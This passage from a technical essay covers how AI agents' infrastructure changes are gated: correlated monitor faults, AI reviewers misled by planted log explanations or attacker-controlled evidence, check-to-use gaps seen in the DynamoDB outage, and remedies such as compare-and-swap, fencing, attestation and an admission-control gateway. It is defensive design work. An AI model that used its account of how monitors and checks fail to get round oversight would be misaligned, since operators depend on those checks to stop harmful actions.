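*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a measure of this weakness, the structural epistemic cut, which is the smallest number of underlying faults that can reach enough observers to decide the outcome. He and Yu use the measure in a later system that decides whether to allow an agent's action.

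Suppose three monitors vote on whether server B is safe to delete, and each gets its data from a telemetry collector. The cut depends on both the collectors and the voting rule:

| Where the monitors get their data | Any two can approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| One collector for all three | 1 | 1 |
| One collector for two, another for the third | 1 | 2 |
| Three separate collectors | 2 | 3 |

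If any two of three monitors can approve a deletion and two of them share a collector, a fault in that collector is enough to cause a wrongful deletion. If each collector independently gives false data 1% of the time, and the monitors repeat what they receive, the vote is wrong 1% of the time. With three separate collectors, the vote is wrong only when at least two give false data at the same time, which happens about 0.03% of the time.

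Adding monitors doesn't fix a low cut. *Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that if a fourth monitor joins but two approvals are still enough, the two that share a collector can still decide the outcome together. The company has to separate their data or require more approvals. With three monitors, requiring all of them to approve raises the cut but also lets any one of them block a safe deletion.

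The cut includes only listed faults. Three separate collectors might all read from the same database, and a fault there would reach all three monitors. Adding the database to the list would reduce the cut from 2 to 1. Listing another shared cause can lower the cut but can't raise it. He and Yu prove that an unsafe approval requires at least as many faults as the cut, but only if the list contains every cause of a wrong vote and every link from those causes to the monitors. They recommend treating unknown links as shared.

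Many of those links are easy to miss. Three collectors may run the same software and share a security hole, or accept commands from the same administrator's account. An attacker who steals that administrator's password controls all three. Burgess's reserve provider can have the same weakness.

Test results provide only weak evidence of independence. Suppose two monitors are each wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one test out of 10,000 on average. If both are actually wrong ten times as often, in one test out of 1,000, there is still about a 37% chance that 1,000 tests will include no joint error (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Even a much longer series of tests wouldn't show whether an attacker could make both monitors fail at once.

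Writing the software separately doesn't guarantee independence either. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of the same program to make a system more reliable. He and Yu note that in classic studies the versions often failed together, because they shared a specification or because some inputs were hard for every team.

### Several AI models as checkers

A company might ask three AI models from different developers to approve each deletion. If all three read the same log, they will all see any false explanation an outsider has planted in it. Some may be less easily misled than others, but the company still has only one source of evidence.

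In votes simulated by He and Yu, any two of three reviewers could approve an action, and one source of evidence was false. When all the reviewers used that source, unsafe actions went through in 97.3% of cases with copies of one model and 96.8% with three different models. When copies of one model used separate sources, the figure was 6.7%. Separate sources also made the reviewers disagree in 91% of cases, up from 26%, which would warn an operator that something was wrong.

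These figures don't show that using different models is useless, because the simulation involved no language models. Its reviewers made errors at rates that He and Yu set, and the comparison left out any fault shared by copies of the same model. The advantage of separate evidence therefore follows largely from these assumptions.

In Dip and colleagues' catalogue experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna were each wrong in about 60% of runs with the faulty catalogue, and Sol in about 90%. If their errors were independent, at least two of the three would be wrong about 79% of the time, so a majority vote could do worse than Terra or Luna alone. But the three models come from one company, so their errors may not be independent. Models from different companies may also share training data and the weaknesses that come with it, and outsiders usually can't check.

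He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for testing real models but haven't reported any results. In one task, an agent proposes deleting a copy of an orders database that is still answering three queries. Amazon's monitoring service wrongly reports no queries, but the network traffic and the database's status page both show activity. Each of three reviewers sees only one source and doesn't see the others' votes. If the two reviewers with true evidence reject the deletion, they outvote the one with the false report.

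That arrangement protects against one faulty metric, but an attacker who controls the database server may be able to falsify more than one source. The status page comes from that server, and the query count may too. If so, the attacker controls two of the three sources, and two votes are enough to approve the deletion. The network traffic would then be the only independent evidence, and only if the cloud provider measures it outside the server.

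## How can a check stay true until the change takes effect?

Three independent monitors can correctly report that server B is safe to delete, but deleting it can still destroy data if the primary server fails before the command takes effect. Engineers call the interval between checking a condition and acting on it the check-to-use gap, or TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use").

Such a gap caused an outage of DynamoDB, Amazon's cloud database service, in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the details. Other programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a new plan of which addresses the service's names should lead to. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, work independently to apply the plans. Before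 it starts, each Enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the one already in place. That night, events ran as follows:

1. One Enactor passed this check, then met unusual delays and had to retry several updates.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans. A second Enactor took one of them and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
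4. At the same moment, the first Enactor applied its old plan to the region's main DynamoDB name, overwriting the newer plan.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which removed every address for that name.

DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 PM Pacific time. Losing the active plan also prevented the automation from applying any later one, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. They traced the fault to DNS by 12:38 AM and restored the records by 2:25 AM. All customers could connect again by 2:40 AM, but problems in other Amazon services lasted until 2:20 PM, about fourteen and a half hours after the outage began.

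The first Enactor's check was correct when it ran, and nobody had forged a report. Each DNS update was a transaction, which kept two Enactors from mixing their plans in one record, but the age check ran before the transaction. The clean-up also seems to have been flawed, because it assumed that nothing was using an old plan.

### Letting the target refuse an outdated change

The strongest remedy is to send the condition along with the change and have the target test it at the moment of writing. In compare-and-swap, the target keeps a version number, raises it with every change, and accepts a new change only if the number is still the one that the writer read. Suppose two writers want to update the same DNS record:

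| Event | Plan in the record | Version |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both read the record, and A then stalls | 110 | 41 |
| B sends "use plan 145 if the version is 41", and the target accepts | 145 | 42 |
| A sends "use plan 111 if the version is 41", and the target refuses | 145 | 42 |

The target has to compare versions and write in a single step. If A read the version and then sent an ordinary write, B could still change the record in between.

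If the target refuses the update, A has to repeat the whole check, including whether its plan is still the newest. If A only reads the new version number and resends plan 111 with "if the version is 42", the target will accept it even if a newer plan exists. Amazon's Enactors retried each update until it succeeded, so adding a version number without changing that retry loop might not have helped.

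A version number protects only the object it belongs to. The clean-up needed a rule such as "delete plan 111 only if no DNS record uses it", which depends on the plan and on every record. The plan's version number wouldn't change when a record started using the plan. As He and Yu point out, conditions that cover several resources need a transaction or some other coordination between them.

Fencing numbers are a slightly weaker remedy, for programs that take turns by holding a lock. Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that takes a lock with a time limit and then pauses for garbage collection. During the pause, the lock expires and another program takes it. The first program then resumes as if it still held the lock and overwrites the other's work. The database HBase used to have this bug.

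With fencing, the lock service gives out a higher number each time a client takes the lock, and the storage rejects any request whose number is lower than the highest it has received. In an example from Hazelcast, which makes software for sharing data between machines, the first client gets number 1 and freezes. A second client then takes the lock, gets a higher number and contacts the storage, so the storage rejects the first client's late write.

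Amazon's plans were already ordered, and their positions in that order could have served as fencing numbers. If each DNS record had rejected any plan older than the newest one already applied to it, the delayed Enactor's update would have failed. AWS has promised to fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans, but hasn't said how.

Fencing is weaker than compare-and-swap because a late write still succeeds if it arrives before the next lock holder's first request. It also can't detect a change made by something that never took the lock.

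### Leases and sealed secrets

A lease is a right that expires. Until it does, whoever granted it won't let anyone else make a conflicting change, so the holder doesn't have to keep checking. Gray and Cheriton proposed the idea in *Leases* (1989) as a way to keep copies of files consistent. They concluded that crashes and lost messages would then slow the system without causing errors, and that short leases would keep the slowdown small.

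That guarantee depends on the holder's timer running out before anyone else's, as emptysqua.re's *Can We Rely On Timers For Distributed Algorithms?* explains. If a lease lasts 60 seconds and each clock may run up to 1% fast or slow, the holder should stop after about 58.8 seconds by its own clock. *The Redlock Algorithm*, which describes a locking method for the Redis database, recommends a similar margin of 1–2%.

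A margin doesn't help if a program freezes after checking its lease. It may see ten seconds left on the lease, freeze for thirty, and then send its write. A demonstration in Chromium's code repository reproduces Kleppmann's example and concludes that leases alone can't guarantee that only one program acts at a time. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of Redis, defended Redlock against Kleppmann's criticism that its timing assumptions made it unsafe where errors matter. But both men accept that fencing numbers give a stronger guarantee when the storage supports them.

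Sealed secrets protect against a change in the machine's software rather than a competing writer. A TPM can seal a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, and release it only while chosen registers contain approved values. If an attacker starts the machine with an altered kernel, the registers don't match and the disk stays locked, without any other machine relying on a report.

The protection ends when the TPM releases the key. An attacker who later takes over the approved kernel can read the key from memory. A stricter arrangement keeps the key inside the TPM, which uses it only while the registers match and rejects the request if a register changes between the check and the use. But an attack on a running kernel may leave the registers unchanged. Sealing also complicates updates, because the machine may be unable to unlock its disk if an administrator installs a new kernel without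 resealing the key to the new register values.

### Small devices that record their own history

Remote attestation has a check-to-use gap too, because it describes a device's memory only at the time of the check. Malware on an electricity meter could falsify readings all month, restore the original program when an attestation request arrives, and pass the check.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) shows why checking more often isn't practical. Attesting 4 KB of program memory on a small processor takes 3.6 million cycles. If malware needs a million cycles to get in, do its work and leave, the device must run for less than a million cycles between checks, which leaves less than 22% of its processor time for its real job.

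RATA instead adds a small circuit that detects every write to program memory. In one version, the circuit copies the time of each write from a secure clock into a protected field. Software can't alter this field because any attempt restarts the device. The attestation result covers the field, so the verifier can compare the time of the last change with that of the last authorised update.

Low-cost devices rarely have a secure clock, so a second version uses the verifier's challenges. Suppose the first attestation after an update uses challenge 801, and the circuit stores 801 in the field. If nothing has changed by the next attestation, which uses challenge 802, the field still contains 801. Suppose malware then gets in and later erases itself. Both actions are writes, so at the following attestation the circuit stores the new challenge, 803, and the verifier detects that the code changed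 after the previous check.

This version works only if the device rejects challenges that don't come from the verifier. Otherwise, malware could send 801 to the device and restore the old value. The verifier must also never reuse a challenge, just as a version number must never repeat.

Either version adds less than 5% to the chip's logic and registers. Attestation can also be faster, because a device whose code hasn't changed needs to attest only to the field. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) gives a time of about 50 milliseconds for this, compared with one second for a full check of 8 KB.

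RATA can also help against malware that moves between devices to avoid each check. Suppose a verifier sends requests to three meters at 2:00, 2:01 and 2:02, and finds that they have had unchanged, approved code since 1:00, 1:20 and 1:10, respectively. All three had approved code from 1:20 to 2:00, so the malware was on none of them during that period. The guarantee ends at the check, however, because RATA detects changes but doesn't prevent them.

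APEX closes a different gap, between checking a program and running it. Ordinary attestation shows that the right program is in memory, but not that the device ever ran it. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, describe the system under an earlier name, VAPE:

1. The verifier sends a fresh challenge and specifies which program to run and where to put its output.
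2. When the program starts at its first instruction, a circuit sets a one-bit flag to 1.
3. The circuit sets the flag back to 0 if anything interrupts the program, if the program stops early, or if anything else alters the program, its output or the challenge before attestation finishes.
4. The device attests to the program, output, challenge and flag together.

If the flag is 1 and everything else matches, the program ran from start to finish after the request and produced that output. This holds even if malware controls all the ordinary software on the device.

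The team demonstrated APEX on a fire sensor with a buzzer. The proof shows that the program read the sensor, but not that there was a fire, because somebody may have held a lighter to the sensor. A proof that the program switched on the buzzer doesn't show that the buzzer sounded, just as the valve light at Three Mile Island didn't show that the valve had closed.

APEX doesn't check whether the program has bugs. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) points out that, by default, APEX doesn't protect against attacks that redirect a running program. APEX also bans interruptions, which is awkward for devices that have to respond quickly to events. *ASAP* (2022) addresses this problem.

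RATA and APEX both need circuits inside the processor, a protected key and an attestation program in read-only memory. They assume the processor follows its specification and nobody has tampered with the hardware. The prototypes used a processor that had a few kilobytes of memory and was implemented on a reprogrammable chip. An agent can't add either method to an ordinary server by installing software.

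### Evidence with an expiry date

*Cognitive Admission Control*, by He and Yu, combines fresh evidence, permission that expires and a final recheck for agents that change cloud systems. One of its examples is an agent that wants to promote a replica to replace the primary database. The agent may have permission to do this, but permission doesn't show that the replica is up to date. The procedure works like this:

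1. The agent submits the exact action it proposes. A policy that the agent can't change turns this into obligations, which are conditions that need evidence. Each obligation specifies which kinds of evidence count and how old they may be.
2. An ordinary program marks each obligation as satisfied, violated or unknown. Missing, expired or conflicting evidence makes it unknown.
3. If an obligation is violated, the program rejects the action. If one is unknown, it requests the missing evidence or refers the decision to a person.
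4. If every obligation is satisfied, the program issues a signed certificate for that one action. The certificate expires no later than the first piece of evidence to expire.
5. A gateway holds the only credentials for the database. Just before sending the command, it checks that the certificate is valid and unused, that the agent still has permission, and that the conditions listed in the certificate still hold.

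For the database, one obligation is that the replica has no missing records, based on a measurement at most two seconds old. Another is that the old primary can no longer accept records, which database engineers call fencing. However often the agent measures the missing records, it won't know whether the second obligation is met until it gets separate evidence.

The sequence of the two steps also matters. He and Yu note that a measurement of zero missing records doesn't rule out a new record arriving before the old primary is cut off. An agent that measures first could miss a customer's order placed a moment later. If it cuts off the old primary first, no new order can make the measurement false.

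A short gap remains between the gateway's recheck and the change. To close it, the database has to test the conditions as it makes the change, as in compare-and-swap, or run the whole operation as one transaction.

He and Yu tested the system in 13 failover scenarios, with 30 variations of each. They ran these on seven versions of the controller, for a total of 2,730 trials, of which 390 used the full system. Four versions show the main differences:

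| Controller | Commands sent | Completed without harm | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks permission only | 390 | 180 | 180 |
| Checks permission and the database's current condition | 180 | 120 | 30 |
| Full system | 150 | 120 | 0 |
| Full system without the final recheck of conditions | 180 | 120 | 30 |

The final recheck prevented harm when the replica went offline after the agent had collected its evidence, but the simpler controller in the second row also caught this. That controller failed only when three approvals shared one faulty source. The full system rejected that case because its policy set a minimum structural cut. The trials therefore give good reason to check again before acting, but less reason to adopt the rest of the system.

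They also provide little evidence of how often the system would fail in practice. The database was a local simulation, and He and Yu constructed the faults around the mechanisms they wanted to test. The 30 variations mostly changed names and, in some scenarios, the number of missing records, so they don't represent 30 different incidents. The tests didn't use a language model. He and Yu also introduced every change in conditions before the final recheck, so they didn't test what happens when conditions change after it.

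### Which remedies need an honest target?

A remedy that works against delays may fail if an attacker controls the target's operating system:

| Remedy | What enforces it | Effect if an attacker controls the target's operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Compare-and-swap and fencing numbers | The target | Fails, because the target can accept an outdated change or falsely report a refusal |
| Lease | Whoever grants it, and the holder's clock | Still keeps honest agents apart, but the attacker can ignore it |
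| Sealed secret | The TPM | Blocks altered start-up software, but not a later takeover |
| RATA and APEX | Circuits in the processor | Still work, within their limits |
| Cognitive Admission Control | The gateway and the sources of evidence | The gateway can still withhold a command, but evidence from the target is unreliable |

A company can sometimes move a check off the suspect machine. If the agent asks the hosting provider to delete server B, the provider can compare a version number in its own records without relying on B's operating system. But this works only if the number changes whenever the relevant condition does. A provider would normally record a new disk or a change of size, but not that B has become the primary database. The company would need a trusted service that controls each change of primary and updates the provider's record before the change takes effect.

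### Limiting the loss when a check fails

An agent can also limit how much damage a wrong decision does. Later in the October outage, new servers went into service before their network settings reached them, so their health checks alternated between passing and failing. Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, automatically removed healthy servers in response, until engineers disabled the automatic removal at 9:36 AM. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove this way, which will work even when the health checks are wrong.

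A staged roll-out applies the same idea to planned changes. Suppose an agent has to patch 1,000 servers and starts with 10. If the patch crashes one server in four, at least one of the 10 will crash about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), and the other 990 will be unaffected. This helps only if the fault appears before the next stage begins and the agent can detect it. If the servers always report that they are healthy, every stage will seem to succeed. The agent should therefore also use an outside measure, such as the number of customer orders that go through. He and Yu add that each stage needs fresh approval, because the evidence for one stage may not hold for the next.

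Some changes are hard to divide into stages. Amazon used a single DNS plan for the whole region because it made capacity easier to manage, so one bad update affected everyone using the region's main DynamoDB name. Customers with replicas of their tables in other regions could still use those.

Undoing a change requires a saved copy of the old state and a working way to restore it. The agent should test the restoration beforehand and keep the old copy until it has confirmed that the new version works. The DynamoDB clean-up instead deleted a plan that was in use, which left a state that the automation couldn't repair.

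An undo can also rely on an outdated check. If an agent restores a database at 10:20 from a backup made at 10:00, it erases the orders placed in between unless it saves them first.

### The cost of waiting for evidence

He and Yu's system blocked the change in 30 trials where it would have been safe but the evidence was unavailable. If the evidence never arrives, a policy like theirs can block an action indefinitely.

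Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual servers, shows how such refusals can spread. A management program holds a lease on each physical server and renews it by checking the server's state every few minutes. Those checks depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual servers already running stayed up, but EC2 wouldn't start new ones on a physical server without a lease. Customers received "insufficient capacity" errors even though the physical servers were there.

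When DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 AM, so many leases needed renewal that the attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries added to the backlog. Engineers began limiting new work and restarting the management programs at 4:14 AM. The leases were back by 5:28 AM, about three hours after the DNS repair. A system that stops when evidence is missing therefore needs a tested way to restart.

A check also needs to recognise invalid answers. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond successfully. During the outage, the system returned invalid answers, so the Support Center blocked legitimate customers.

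For accidental faults, an agent can compare the cost of waiting with the risk of acting. Suppose the primary database stops responding, and the agent can't tell whether it has failed or only lost its connection to the agent. Each minute offline costs $1,000. If the agent promotes the replica while the old primary is still taking orders, reconciling the two sets of records will cost $200,000. If past incidents suggest a 5% chance that the old primary is still taking orders, the expected loss from acting now is $10,000, so waiting makes sense only if the agent expects to learn which fault occurred within ten minutes. This comparison doesn't work against an attacker, who can choose when to cut the connection, so the agent has to use the possible-states test instead.

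The agent may not need to wait for the old primary. Once the hosting provider has cut that server's power, it can't accept any more orders, whichever explanation was right. The agent can then promote the replica without creating two primaries, and keep the old disk in case it holds the only copy of some recent orders.
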